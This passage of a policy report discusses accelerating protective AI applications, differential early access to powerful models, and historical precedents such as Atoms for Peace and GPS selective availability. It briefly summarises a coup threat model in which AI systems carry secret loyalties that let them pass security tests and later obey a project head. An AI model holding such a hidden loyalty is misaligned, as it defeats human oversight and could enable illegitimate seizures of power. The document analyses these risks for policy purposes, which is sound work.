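Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build most valuable AI applications soon after they become possible, so they don't expect anyone to bring an important one forward by decades. The most obviously profitable applications might be sped up by a few weeks or months, while those that are hard to imagine or that nobody has much reason to pay for could be sped up by many months or even years. When AI is improving quickly, they think a few months might be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the danger it protects against.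 They suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on this, and that the right share may eventually exceed half.

Coordination tools are the riskiest of these proposals, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this. A small group could use them to take and keep power. Tools that bind people to a promise could also bind them to a threat. For example, a government might put a machine in charge of retaliation so that nobody could talk it into backing down, then demand concessions from its neighbours. People might also commit permanently to a choice before they understand it well enough.

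Nielsen's objection that informed people disagree about what counts as protective applies to the whole list, and he gives other examples besides the missile shield. The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack deters war, but it requires weapons that can destroy a country. Vaccines protect people, but a government could withhold them from an enemy population. Some people hope technology for changing the climate will reduce the harm from global warming, but Bostrom has given it as an example of something not to develop if it would let individuals act alone. Connecting brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or it might give companies and governments a way to influence people's thoughts.

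Surveillance is a particularly awkward item on the Forethought list. In 2002 Bostrom counted it among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. The list includes AI that would watch for people building weapons while protecting everyone else's privacy. How protective this would be depends on who runs it and whether it keeps other people's information private in practice.

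The disagreement seems less serious for narrow tools. Few people would object to software that repairs a known flaw in a hospital scanner, although an attacker might learn from the repair. Nielsen himself finds present-day cases such as fireproof building materials reasonably clear, and thinks the difficulty is in guessing long-run effects. That favours specific protections over general tools for forecasting and negotiation, even though the general tools might do more good if they worked as intended.

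### Three possible orders

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025) describes three possibilities for the order in which AI's large effects on the world could arrive if people don't intervene.

| Trajectory | What happens first | What to prepare now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI changes little until it begins rapidly improving itself, and the world suddenly faces systems far beyond human ability | Automated safety research; a way for developers to slow down together |
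| Turbocharged economy | AI agents speed up business and science, making some people very rich and many redundant, before AI's self-improvement takes off | Legal and technical rules for agents; checks on concentrated power |
| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and negotiate | Ways to tell which tools deserve trust; plans that use the new ability to coordinate |

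The order matters because each change affects how well people can handle the next. In the first trajectory, governments would have to handle the most powerful systems with roughly the institutions they have now. In the third, they might already have good forecasts and better ways of reaching agreements, or they might depend on assistants that mislead them.

People could try to change the order, for example by getting forecasting tools into use before AI can do most AI research, or they could accept the order and make an early change go better, for example by testing assistants for honesty before most people rely on them. Forethought's article gives two reasons to concentrate on early changes: they are easier to predict, and people living after them can work on the later ones, probably with a lot of help from AI. Forethought also accepts that some later problems need early preparation.

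One reply is that people should prepare for the silent trajectory even if it is unlikely, because it is the most dangerous. The article responds that today's systems already seem close to causing large changes, and that technology rarely advances in one great leap. It adds that probably no one is well placed to help if such a leap does come. This last point is rather weak, because people could become better placed by working on the problem.

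The data from 2026 look most like the turbocharged economy. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies described few layoffs but less hiring. But AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own products. Johnston and colleagues found that a typical OpenAI researcher had AI generate more than 50 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 13 times for a typical employee in a legal role. The amount of text is a poor measure of progress, but the rest of the economy is evidently not changing before AI research does, so forecasting and negotiation tools may have less time to get ahead of AI research than the third trajectory assumes.

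### Preparing data and tests

Preparing the data that developers train and test models on probably requires permission from fewer people than any other way to bring a use of AI forward. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest, for example, that anyone who wants AI to help people avoid serious mistakes could collect past decisions that went wrong. Researchers could keep the working notes they now throw away, so that models can learn how researchers reached their results as well as what the results were.

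Tests can matter more than examples. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Long code is tedious to read, but once someone has written good tests for it, a computer can check any number of attempts. For the hospital tool, engineers could collect several hundred known flaws and write two tests for each, one to check that a repair closes the flaw and another to check that the scanner still works. Developers could then train on these tests and compete for higher scores.

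This is up to those who hold the records and know what good work looks like, such as hospitals, laboratories and the maintainers of free software. Funders can pay them, or offer a prize for a better test. Some uses will be harder to bring forward this way. A forecast about next year takes a year to check, so developers have to use past events and make sure the model hasn't already read what happened. And a test of how well a model finds software flaws is as useful to someone training an attacker's model as to a defender.

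### Building software around the model

A model often does better when other software gives it the right documents, lets it use tools and divides a long job into steps. Developers call this software *scaffolding*. Any small company with access to a good model can build it, but when a developer restricts a model to selected partners, only those partners can build scaffolding for that model.

Such software may not stay useful for long. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of older automatic translation systems, which neural networks made obsolete. If scaffolding lets today's model do something that the next model will do unaided in seven months, the work brings that ability forward by seven months at most. That could be very valuable if the danger comes in the fifth month, but nearly worthless if it is three years away. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt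 therefore suggest aiming such work at the near term, or putting the money into good data, which developers can reuse with the next model.

Early software can have a longer effect if it makes one way of building AI more popular than another. An agent that works through written steps is easier for people to follow than one trained as a single system. If the first useful tools work in steps, later developers may build on them, much as railway companies matched their track to existing lines. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are less confident about this, because a rich company can back a rival approach and because the better-performing approach may win whatever anyone does.

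### Deciding where the computing goes

As AI does more of the research, progress on a problem depends increasingly on how much computing power it gets. A company whose agents work six hours for each hour its staff work can speed up a project by assigning it more agents, without hiring anyone. More computing power can also improve some finished products, since a model that works longer on a question often gives a better answer.

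The leaders of AI companies, and governments that own or pay for large computers, mostly control which uses come first, so everyone else has to persuade them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to start building support before AI can do most of the research, so that safety and security are among the first problems to get a lot of automated work. A company will find it easiest to do protective work that also helps sell its products, such as computer security. Other protective work takes computing time that the company could have used to keep up with its rivals.

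### Removing what stands in the way

Sometimes people don't use a model even though it can already do the job. The interface may be confusing, a hospital may not trust the supplier, or a government department may have no rule that lets it act on an AI system's advice. Some organisations would use a tool only if another technology kept their data private. People Anthropic interviewed at companies said the most valuable uses often required them to reorganise jobs and workplaces, which a better model doesn't do.

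It helps to find out which obstacle matters most. Suppose a hospital can use a repair tool only if it has a list of its machines, permission from their makers and someone to check the repairs. The chances of having these within a year are 90%, 90% and 20%. If the three are independent, the chance of having them all is 16%. Making certain that the hospital has the list raises this only to 18%, but increasing the chance of finding a checker from 20% to 60% raises it to 49%.

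The institutions adopting AI and their regulators control most of these obstacles, but outsiders can help by designing a better interface or training staff. Subsidizing use of the model would probably help less, if other customers respond to price as weakly as Anthropic's did in 2025.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend work that involves people, or experiments that have to wait for living things to grow, because AI will be slow to automate it. Of all the ways to hasten a use, this work is perhaps the least likely to become redundant as AI gets cheaper. A model may be able to write next year, for almost nothing, the software that a team is writing today, but a hospital board that needs six months to approve a new procedure will probably still need six months next year.

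### Promising to buy

A large buyer can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet and pay only if it passes a stated test. Suppose a company could develop the hospital tool for $8 million. It thinks the tool has a 70% chance of working and, if it works, a 50% chance of bringing in $15 million from hospitals. The expected income is 0.7 × 0.5 × $15 million = $5.25 million, so the company doesn't start. If a health ministry promises to buy $15 million worth of any tool that passes the test, the expected income rises to $10.5 million and the project becomes worth doing.

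Health ministries, defence departments, hospital chains and insurers can make such promises, as can foundations rich enough for developers to believe them. But the buyer has to write the test before anyone has built the product, and a company may build something that passes the test but is of little use in a real hospital. The buyer may also overpay. If, a year later, better AI has cut the development cost to $1 million, the ministry will have promised $15 million for a tool it could have bought for much less. It can reduce that risk by offering $15 million for a tool that arrives within twelve months and much less for a later one.

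### What six months can change

Suppose forecasters expect AI to help novices design dangerous viruses, and expect a reliable system for screening orders of genetic material to arrive 4 months later. They are unsure about both dates, and the gap between them follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 months. The screening system then has a 31% chance of coming first. A project that brings its expected date forward by 6 months, to 2 months before the danger, raises that chance to 60%.

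| Months brought forward | Chance that protection comes first | Average time without protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 5.6 months |
| 1 | 35% | 4.9 months |
| 3 | 45% | 3.7 months |
| 6 | 60% | 2.3 months |
| 12 | 84% | 0.7 months |

In the last column, cases where protection comes first count as zero months. That column is the better guide if each unprotected month adds about the same risk. The chance that protection comes first matters more if somebody would use the dangerous capability as soon as it appeared.

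The same 6 months would achieve much less if the two dates were far apart. If the protection were expected 20 months late, its chance of coming first would rise only from about 0.6% to 4%. The result also depends on how uncertain the forecasts are. If the expected gap were again 4 months but the standard deviation were 24 months, the project would raise the chance from 43% to 53%, because luck would affect the order more than the project would.

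Companies may also respond to a foundation paying for a screening system by dropping similar work of their own and putting their engineers on something else. If that work would have gained 5 of the 6 months, the project's net effect is 1 month, and the chance rises from 31% to only 35%. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call such effects swamping and substitution. They think the market might take a year or two to adjust, by which time the danger may have passed. They also recommend choosing uses that companies have little reason to develop, since there would be less company work to displace. This advice is convincing for epidemic warnings but much less so for forecasting tools, which traders will pay for.

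The project could also bring the danger closer. If it taught developers something that sped up AI in general, so that the virus-designing ability arrived 2 months sooner, the net gain would be 4 months and the chance of protection coming first would be 50%. If that ability also arrived 6 months sooner, the chance would stay at 31% and everyone would have half a year less to prepare in other ways. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this is a minor worry for uses such as negotiation, which have little to do with how developers build AI. They take it more seriously for automated research, where methods for one field may carry over to another.

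Delaying the danger by 6 months would also raise the chance to 60%. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer to speed up protection because one group can do that alone, whereas a developer that agrees to wait may lose its place to another. Speeding up a useful tool also provokes less opposition. But a group that can act without anyone's agreement can also speed up a use that most other people would consider dangerous. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different views evaluate such work and keep re-evaluating it. A funder could require this before each payment, though the evaluations would take up some of the months it is trying to gain.

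## Who should get powerful AI first?

A tool for isolating old hospital machines could go first to hospitals, the machines' manufacturers, or the security firms that both hire. The developer of a powerful general model has many more candidates, and the best choice for one capability may be a poor choice for another.

### Five candidates

*Cyber defenders* have the simplest case, because their early repairs outlast the head start, though early access may protect people less well in biology.

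*Public agencies* have to understand a technology before they can regulate it or respond to its misuse, and a few also defend other people's networks.

*Safety researchers* can look for dangerous behaviour before many people depend on a model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Without it, they can't help developers find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

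*Scientists* could use a better model to find treatments sooner, which would also benefit people who never use the model. But scientists are seldom racing an adversary, so a six-month wait sets them back by about six months. Restrictions aimed at others can also affect them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an older model answered any biology or chemistry questions that the safeguards flagged, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

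A developer can also release a model to *everyone at once*. Nobody then has to decide who deserves it, and people may find uses that the developer wouldn't have thought of. But attackers get it on the same day as defenders.

### The differential access framework

The most detailed plan for favouring defenders is *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It proposes *differential access*, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to a capability than likely attackers get. The report offers developers three approaches.

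| Approach | When to use it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Releases the model openly, or helps defenders adopt it with early trials or subsidies |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Checks who users are and lets trusted groups do more than the public |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would let a criminal gang hack as well as a government | Admits a few vetted defenders and monitors them closely |

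The harm a model will do is hard to predict, so IAPS suggests judging the model by its hacking ability instead. A scale from Britain's AI Security Institute rates this ability from 0 (no skill) to 6 (well-funded government hackers), with people who have a few years' experience in between. A developer should use the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5.

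If an open-weight model is already as good as a new model, restricting the new one mostly deprives honest users, and its developer may do better to promote it. A developer can also add safeguards to a dangerous model and release that weaker version publicly. But outsiders can make a released model more dangerous by building better software around it, so developers have to allow for that when they score the model.

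IAPS imagines managed access with three tiers. Companies in the top tier could use the model to automate entire attacks, which would let them test their own systems. Smaller security firms could have it write a demonstration attack for a particular flaw, but not plan a campaign against a named target. Everybody else would get the model with its full safeguards.

Denying access by default leaves most defenders unprepared if a hostile government builds an equivalent model or someone steals the original. As a partial remedy, IAPS suggests that whoever controls the model could attack other organisations' systems at their request and tell them what weaknesses it found, without giving them access to the model.

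To choose the recipients, a developer first sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in free software, and then rates each organisation on *criticality*, which is how much other people would suffer if it failed, and *maturity*, which is how safely and quickly it could put AI to use. IAPS gives priority to critical organisations that can use AI immediately, which it calls keystone defenders, and to critical organisations that need help. Independent security researchers come next because they are less critical but can find flaws in software that many others use. They are numerous and hard to supervise, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model became more dangerous.

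### A cloud company and a small hospital

A large cloud company is an obvious keystone defender. Amazon Web Services, for example, has about 30% of the world market for cloud infrastructure. When such a company fixes a flaw in its software, its customers benefit without having to understand the flaw. But its failures spread just as widely. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers hid malicious code in a routine update from one software supplier, and the update reached about 18,000 organisations.

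IAPS expects companies like this to adopt AI eventually without encouragement, because they have valuable secrets and customers to protect. Early access mainly changes when they adopt it. IAPS suggests that developers could agree to give major software makers a standard period, such as 90 days, to search their own products before a wider release.

A small hospital is harder to rank. It has few users and nobody else's software depends on it, so it would score low on several of IAPS's measures of criticality, although hospitals as a group are plainly critical. *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026) describes small and rural health organisations as among the most vulnerable parts of the country's critical infrastructure. IAPS also wants recipients of advanced capabilities to have reasonably good security and a record of dealing with incidents.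 A hospital with one overworked computer technician may well fail that test. If it received the model anyway, it would have to protect the model too, and it would have a list of flaws in machines that only their manufacturers can repair.

IAPS proposes giving access to organisations that serve a hospital, such as equipment makers and firms that run security for many clients. The hospital itself may need a simpler tool. IAPS lists five attacks on critical infrastructure, and in each one the main problem was the system's setup rather than a flaw in the product. The Colonial Pipeline attackers of 2021, for instance, got in through a remote connection that didn't require a second proof of identity. Software that lists a hospital's machines and checks their settings might prevent more break-ins than the best flaw-finding model, and it would be much less useful to a criminal.

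Someone still has to pay for differential access. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from IAPS, recommends that governments offer grants and training and run some defensive services themselves. Project Lifeline 250, a pilot in South Carolina, takes a similar approach. Starks (2026) reports in *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* that it connects rural hospitals with technology firms that provide free services for six months. Muoio (2026) reports in *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* that the state and federal governments are also using it to evaluate tools for the whole country.

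Even if nobody planned the pilot with Mythos Preview in mind, its timing shows how late such help can come. The pilot began in late October 2026, more than six months after Anthropic's partners got access to the model and about a week before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### When attackers move to weaker targets

Protecting strong organisations can leave weak ones worse off. Suppose a gang attempts 100 break-ins a month, 50 at large companies, where 10% succeed, and 50 at small hospitals, where 20% succeed. That makes 15 successful break-ins, 5 at companies and 10 at hospitals. The companies then get an AI model that cuts the gang's success rate against them to 2%. If the gang doesn't change its targets, the total falls to 11. But if it moves 40 of its attempts from companies to hospitals, the total rises to about 18, nearly all of them at hospitals.

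Giving the companies access would still reduce the total harm if a break-in at a company did more than about 1.7 times as much damage as one at a hospital. Judging by the SolarWinds break-in, that seems likely for a cloud company. The calculation also leaves out the benefit that the cloud company's repairs bring to hospitals using its software. But the hospitals in the example still suffer 18 break-ins instead of 10, which is a good reason to help them at the same time rather than to keep the model from the cloud company.

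### Why governments may need to start early

Government departments are often slow to adopt AI. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the American federal government was falling behind private companies in its use of AI. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Civilian agencies had old computer systems, slow purchasing rules and few technical staff. Officials also had little to gain from a successful experiment and could get into trouble for a failed one.

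Forethought expects the gap between agencies and companies to widen even if agencies keep adopting AI. Suppose the longest job an AI agent can do doubles every year, and an agency is always two years behind companies. When companies have agents that can do an 8-hour job, the agency has agents that can do a 2-hour job. Two years later, the companies' agents can do a 32-hour job and the agency's an 8-hour job. The lag is still two years, but the difference has grown from 6 hours to 24.

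One reason to catch up is that regulators may need AI to test new models, follow what companies do with them and respond to attacks. Another is that officials who don't understand the technology have to trust the companies that sell it to them. Forethought's most original argument is that an agency that waits for a crisis may automate a lot at once, when AI systems are more powerful and the companies selling them have more bargaining power over it. An agency that adopts AI gradually can test it on unimportant work and train its staff.

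Early adoption has dangers too. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could quietly influence its decisions or read its data, and rival countries might respond by automating their own armed forces faster. Forethought therefore favours measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and organising data. It also suggests preparing teams of experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency.

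A year later, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 69% more than for 2024. Clearer reporting rules probably account for some of the increase. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or hadn't reached deployment. Agencies left out some of the required risk-management information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. These figures give some support to Forethought's worries about both slow and careless adoption.

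Brookings also notes that federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year. An agency that first asks for money when a new model appears will miss all of a seven-month head start. Giving agencies access first therefore achieves little unless they already have staff, usable data and some money they can spend at short notice.

### How exclusive access could concentrate power

The main argument against selective access is that whoever has exclusive use of powerful AI may gain power over everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the extreme case, a coup, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running, and any of those soldiers or officials can refuse or warn others. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle, even in an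 established democracy.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that person.
- The head of an AI project gives its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later obey the project's head instead of the army.
- A few senior people keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power until a coup is within reach.

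Selective access could make the last of these more likely. Suppose a company decides, perhaps rightly, that its best model is too dangerous to release. A few executives can still use it without safeguards. Rivals, journalists and legislators don't know what it can do, so they can't prepare for it. If the model also speeds up the company's research, the executives' advantage grows while the restriction lasts.

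The report recommends that AI projects make and enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent groups. It recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI and supervise the leading projects more closely. Governments would also buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that secretly loyal AI from one company could not control all of those systems.

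Most of these safeguards are compatible with selective access. A legislature and its auditors could receive the same model as the president's staff without the public, or any criminals, getting it. Protection against a coup depends on some recipients being able and willing to stop the others. A few institutions that can refuse the government's demands would offer more protection than a hundred companies that depend on its goodwill.

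The scenario requires AI far more capable than a model that finds software flaws, and nobody could stage a coup with seven months' access to Mythos Preview. Smaller concentrations of power are a more immediate concern. RUSI notes that being known as a trusted partner of the American government can help an AI company win contracts. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes unequal access to these capabilities and urges India to update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure, which India can do without anybody's permission.

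### The case for broad access

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should stop trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Like Toner, they argue that such controls would have to become harsher as training gets cheaper. They also think the controls would make society more fragile. If governments rely on keeping a model secret, one leak can defeat the policy. If most products depend on the same few models, attackers can exploit one weakness in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to make them safer.

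Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Their proposals include paying people to find flaws, helping defenders adopt AI, building early-warning systems, and promoting competition, partly through open-weight models. They admit that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops that way.

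*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, supports the same case with the history of fuzzers. These programs feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail, and they have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders paid for much of their development and know their own systems better than attackers do.

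This is good evidence about finding flaws, but weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, whose clearest advance, according to Epoch AI, was in turning flaws into working attacks. A criminal with a fuzzer still needed skill to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that teenagers could bring down major websites for a period in the early internet, and that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

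They are less opposed to a short head start than their general position suggests. In the later essay they write that testing models before release could give defenders more time if done well. They call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient", because schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended and restrictions gain a few months at most. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns that it sets a precedent for less careful companies. IAPS also wants governments to help weak but critical organisations. The disagreement is over indefinite restrictions, and over how much money and attention should go into access controls rather than repairs.

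### Who should do the choosing

IAPS wrote its framework for developers, but governments and independent bodies could also decide who gets access, or at least share the decision.

| Who chooses | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best, but may not know which hospitals or power stations are weakest | Wants to avoid a disaster, but also to please large customers | Answers mainly to owners and courts |
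| A government | Knows more about threats and critical services, but needs the developer's help to understand the model | Wants security, but may favour its own agencies or punish a company it dislikes | Answers to voters, legislators and courts, if they can see what it did |
| An independent body | Knows what the others let it see | Has less to gain from the result, but depends on funders and continued access | Has no voters, so it needs a clear mandate and published reasons |

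Governments look best on accountability, but only if they act in the open. RUSI compares an American executive order of June 2026 with the European Union's AI Act. The order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government sees early, while the Act gives an office published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. A European company can read the law and object to how officials apply it, but nobody outside the American government can check whether a model crossed the secret threshold. The Stimson Center adds that Washington tightened its controls soon after a public quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so people reasonably wondered whether safety was the only motive.

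Leaving the decision to companies has its own problems. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access developers have given them. It also thinks a company that negotiates with a government alone is easier to pressure than one that can point to a standard shared by the whole industry. Independent evaluators can't demand much while nobody has agreed what adequate access means. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, for example, asks for "appropriate access" without defining it.

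It makes more sense to divide the work of arranging early access among the developer, a government and an independent body than to give it all to one of them. The developer can measure what the model does. The government can identify the critical organisations and pay to help those that can't manage on their own. The independent body can then check the selection and hear complaints.

### Conditions for a fair head start

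Selective access is easiest to defend when it has a time limit. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, a restriction mainly affects people who obey it. A developer could announce a deadline for wider release and promise to release the model sooner if a comparable open-weight model appears. If it wants to extend the deadline, it should have to explain what defenders would do with the extra time.

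If a developer publishes its criteria for early access, outsiders can see whether it is choosing the organisations that most need protection or simply its best customers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Attackers would learn very little from early-access criteria such as how many people depend on an organisation and how well it protects its own systems. A developer may have good reason to keep some recipients' names secret, since named recipients become targets for anyone who wants to steal their access.

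An *appeal* has to be quick, because one that takes three months uses up 43% of a seven-month head start. While a hospital that was refused access waits for an answer, a security firm that already has access could check the hospital's systems. People also can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it switched users to a weaker model without telling them if its safeguards flagged them for suspected distillation. Researchers complained, and Anthropic made the switch visible two days later.

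An outside audit should establish whether recipients used the model to repair things, and whether anyone used it to attack a competitor or spy on an opponent. It should also cover the developer's own staff and any government agency that received the model early. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about these two groups, and an auditor who sees only the partners' records would miss them.

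## What did earlier attempts to steer first uses achieve?

The United States government was deciding who should get powerful technologies, and for what, long before AI developers had to. It shared nuclear reactors with other countries, gave civilians a worse satellite navigation signal than it gave its own forces, restricted exports of strong encryption, and bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits. Japan's shoguns tried to stop firearms altogether, but none of these efforts went that far. The questions for each are whether it changed who used the technology first or what they used it for, how long the change lasted, and whether it affected the eventual outcome.

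### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for civilian use. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, was at first meant to reduce the threat from arsenals big enough to destroy most of America's major cities, according to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *International Nuclear Controls* (2021). It failed at that, because the American and Soviet arsenals went on growing for years.

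Efforts to spread peaceful nuclear technology changed who had the technology and what they first used it for. Its first uses had been bombs, but now countries without bombs received research reactors, fuel and training. However, the same knowledge and equipment can help a country build a weapon. A power reactor produces plutonium as a by-product, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it further for a bomb. The plutonium in the nuclear device India tested in 1974 came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

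Matthew Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that India was not a special case. He studied more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), sets out the method. For each country in each year, he counted all the agreements so far that entitled it to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He then estimated how this total affected the country's *hazard*, roughly the chance that a country without a weapons programme starts one in a given year. He controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, recent military disputes, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade.

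Each additional agreement raised the hazard by about 11%. Increases in this kind of model compound, so the eight agreements that Argentina added between 1968 and 1978 would have raised its hazard by about 130%. (Fuhrmann adds the increases instead, which gives 88%.) Having a long-standing rival raised the hazard far more, by 868%. A country might also sign agreements because it already wants a bomb, but the agreements still had an effect when Fuhrmann estimated both directions of influence together. He concluded that even training scientists makes the spread of nuclear weapons more likely.

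The 11% estimate is uncertain. Fuhrmann's standard error implies a 95% range from almost zero to about 24%, and the estimate falls below 2% without controls for wealth, rivalries and other factors.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller looked at power reactors instead of agreements. He pointed out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power station. Between 1954 and 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, compared with 0.25% for a country without one. If reactors under construction are included, the chance is higher for countries with reactors, at 0.51% compared with 0.20%. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, that difference was no longer statistically significant, though his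 best estimate still gave such countries 40% higher odds. All these percentages are based on only about 15 programmes, so there could still be a moderate effect in either direction.

The timing supports Miller more clearly. Of the 17 countries that sought nuclear weapons from 1954 onwards, only five had begun building power reactors before doing so. One of the five was Iran, where construction had stopped by the time the weapons programme began.

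Miller thinks nuclear power stations also restrain the governments that own them. The stations attract inspectors and spies, and most need foreign fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor. A government caught seeking a bomb could therefore lose its fuel supply. Governments that wanted a bomb were often better off building secret facilities and no power stations. Israel, Iraq and North Korea all made a lot of progress this way before American intelligence understood how far they had got.

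Suppliers had to work to create this restraint. In *Supply to Deny*, Rebecca Davis Gibbons writes that most major suppliers responded to India's test by helping only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements. She finds that the offer of technology persuaded countries to join these agreements, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the world's countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the United States also objected to planned exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, it blocked at least some of the exports or got stricter safeguards in each case.

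Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. A research reactor and a few years' training give a country knowledge without making it depend much on anyone, while a power station makes it depend on a foreign supplier for decades. But neither estimate deserves much weight by itself. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested 31 factors that earlier studies had considered important. Few of them did much to explain which countries had sought nuclear weapons, and even fewer helped to predict it.

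More than 30 countries now have commercial nuclear power stations and only nine have nuclear weapons, according to Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026). Many people in the 1950s feared a much worse result, but it isn't clear how much credit Atoms for Peace deserves. If the United States had kept its reactors to itself, other suppliers would probably have sold theirs, perhaps with fewer conditions. The programme's most durable achievement was that other countries came to depend on suppliers who cared about safeguards, and that may not last. Gibbons (2021) finds little evidence that Russia and China insist on the strictest safeguards. Both have agreed to help with Egypt's planned reactor at El Dabaa, although Egypt refuses to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

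### A worse signal for civilians

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. Each satellite broadcasts the time it sends its signal. During the 1990s, the American military deliberately added a small, constantly changing error to this time under a policy called *selective availability*. An error of 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) makes a satellite seem 30 metres closer or farther away than it is, because radio signals travel 30 metres in that time. Military receivers could remove the error, but civilian receivers were accurate only to within 100 metres, according to the government's page *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*.

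Civilians soon found a way round this, called *differential GPS*. An operator puts a receiver at a precisely surveyed spot and calculates the true distance to each satellite. If one satellite's signal gives a distance 30 metres too long, the station broadcasts a correction of minus 30 metres. The station and a nearby ship receive the same false time from that satellite, so the ship can apply the same correction, and the military couldn't hide the error from the station alone.

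The corrections also removed some of the error caused by the atmosphere, which was unrelated to the policy. *GPS Accuracy*, another government page, acknowledges that such systems can make civilian GPS more accurate than the basic military service. The US Coast Guard was one of the organisations broadcasting corrections, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), so part of the American government was spending money to undo what another part was doing.

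President Clinton (2000), in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ended the policy from midnight on May 1, 2000. He said that civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. Nobody had to buy a new receiver to benefit. Officials had predicted accuracy to within 20 metres, but *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that measurements made for the Air Force in the first few hours found a horizontal error of only 2.8 metres.

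The government had several reasons to stop degrading the GPS signal. A textbook from O'Reilly says that threat assessments found the change would have minimal impact on national security. The military was developing ways to deny GPS to an enemy in one region, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide, as the government explains in *Selective Availability*. There was also a commercial reason, as Europe was then planning a navigation system of its own. Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability* says that the head of NASA flew to a conference in Edinburgh to announce the decision to the world, and particularly to Europe. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal this way, according to an archived version of *Selective Availability*.

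So the policy kept precise positioning from some civilians for about ten years, but those with a good reason to pay for it, such as shipping companies and surveyors, could buy receivers that used corrections. A driver with a cheap receiver could not tell which of two nearby roads the car was on. The policy probably delayed consumer uses such as car navigation more than it hindered any well-organised enemy. Any difference it makes to GPS users today is hard to find.

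### Encryption in the 1990s

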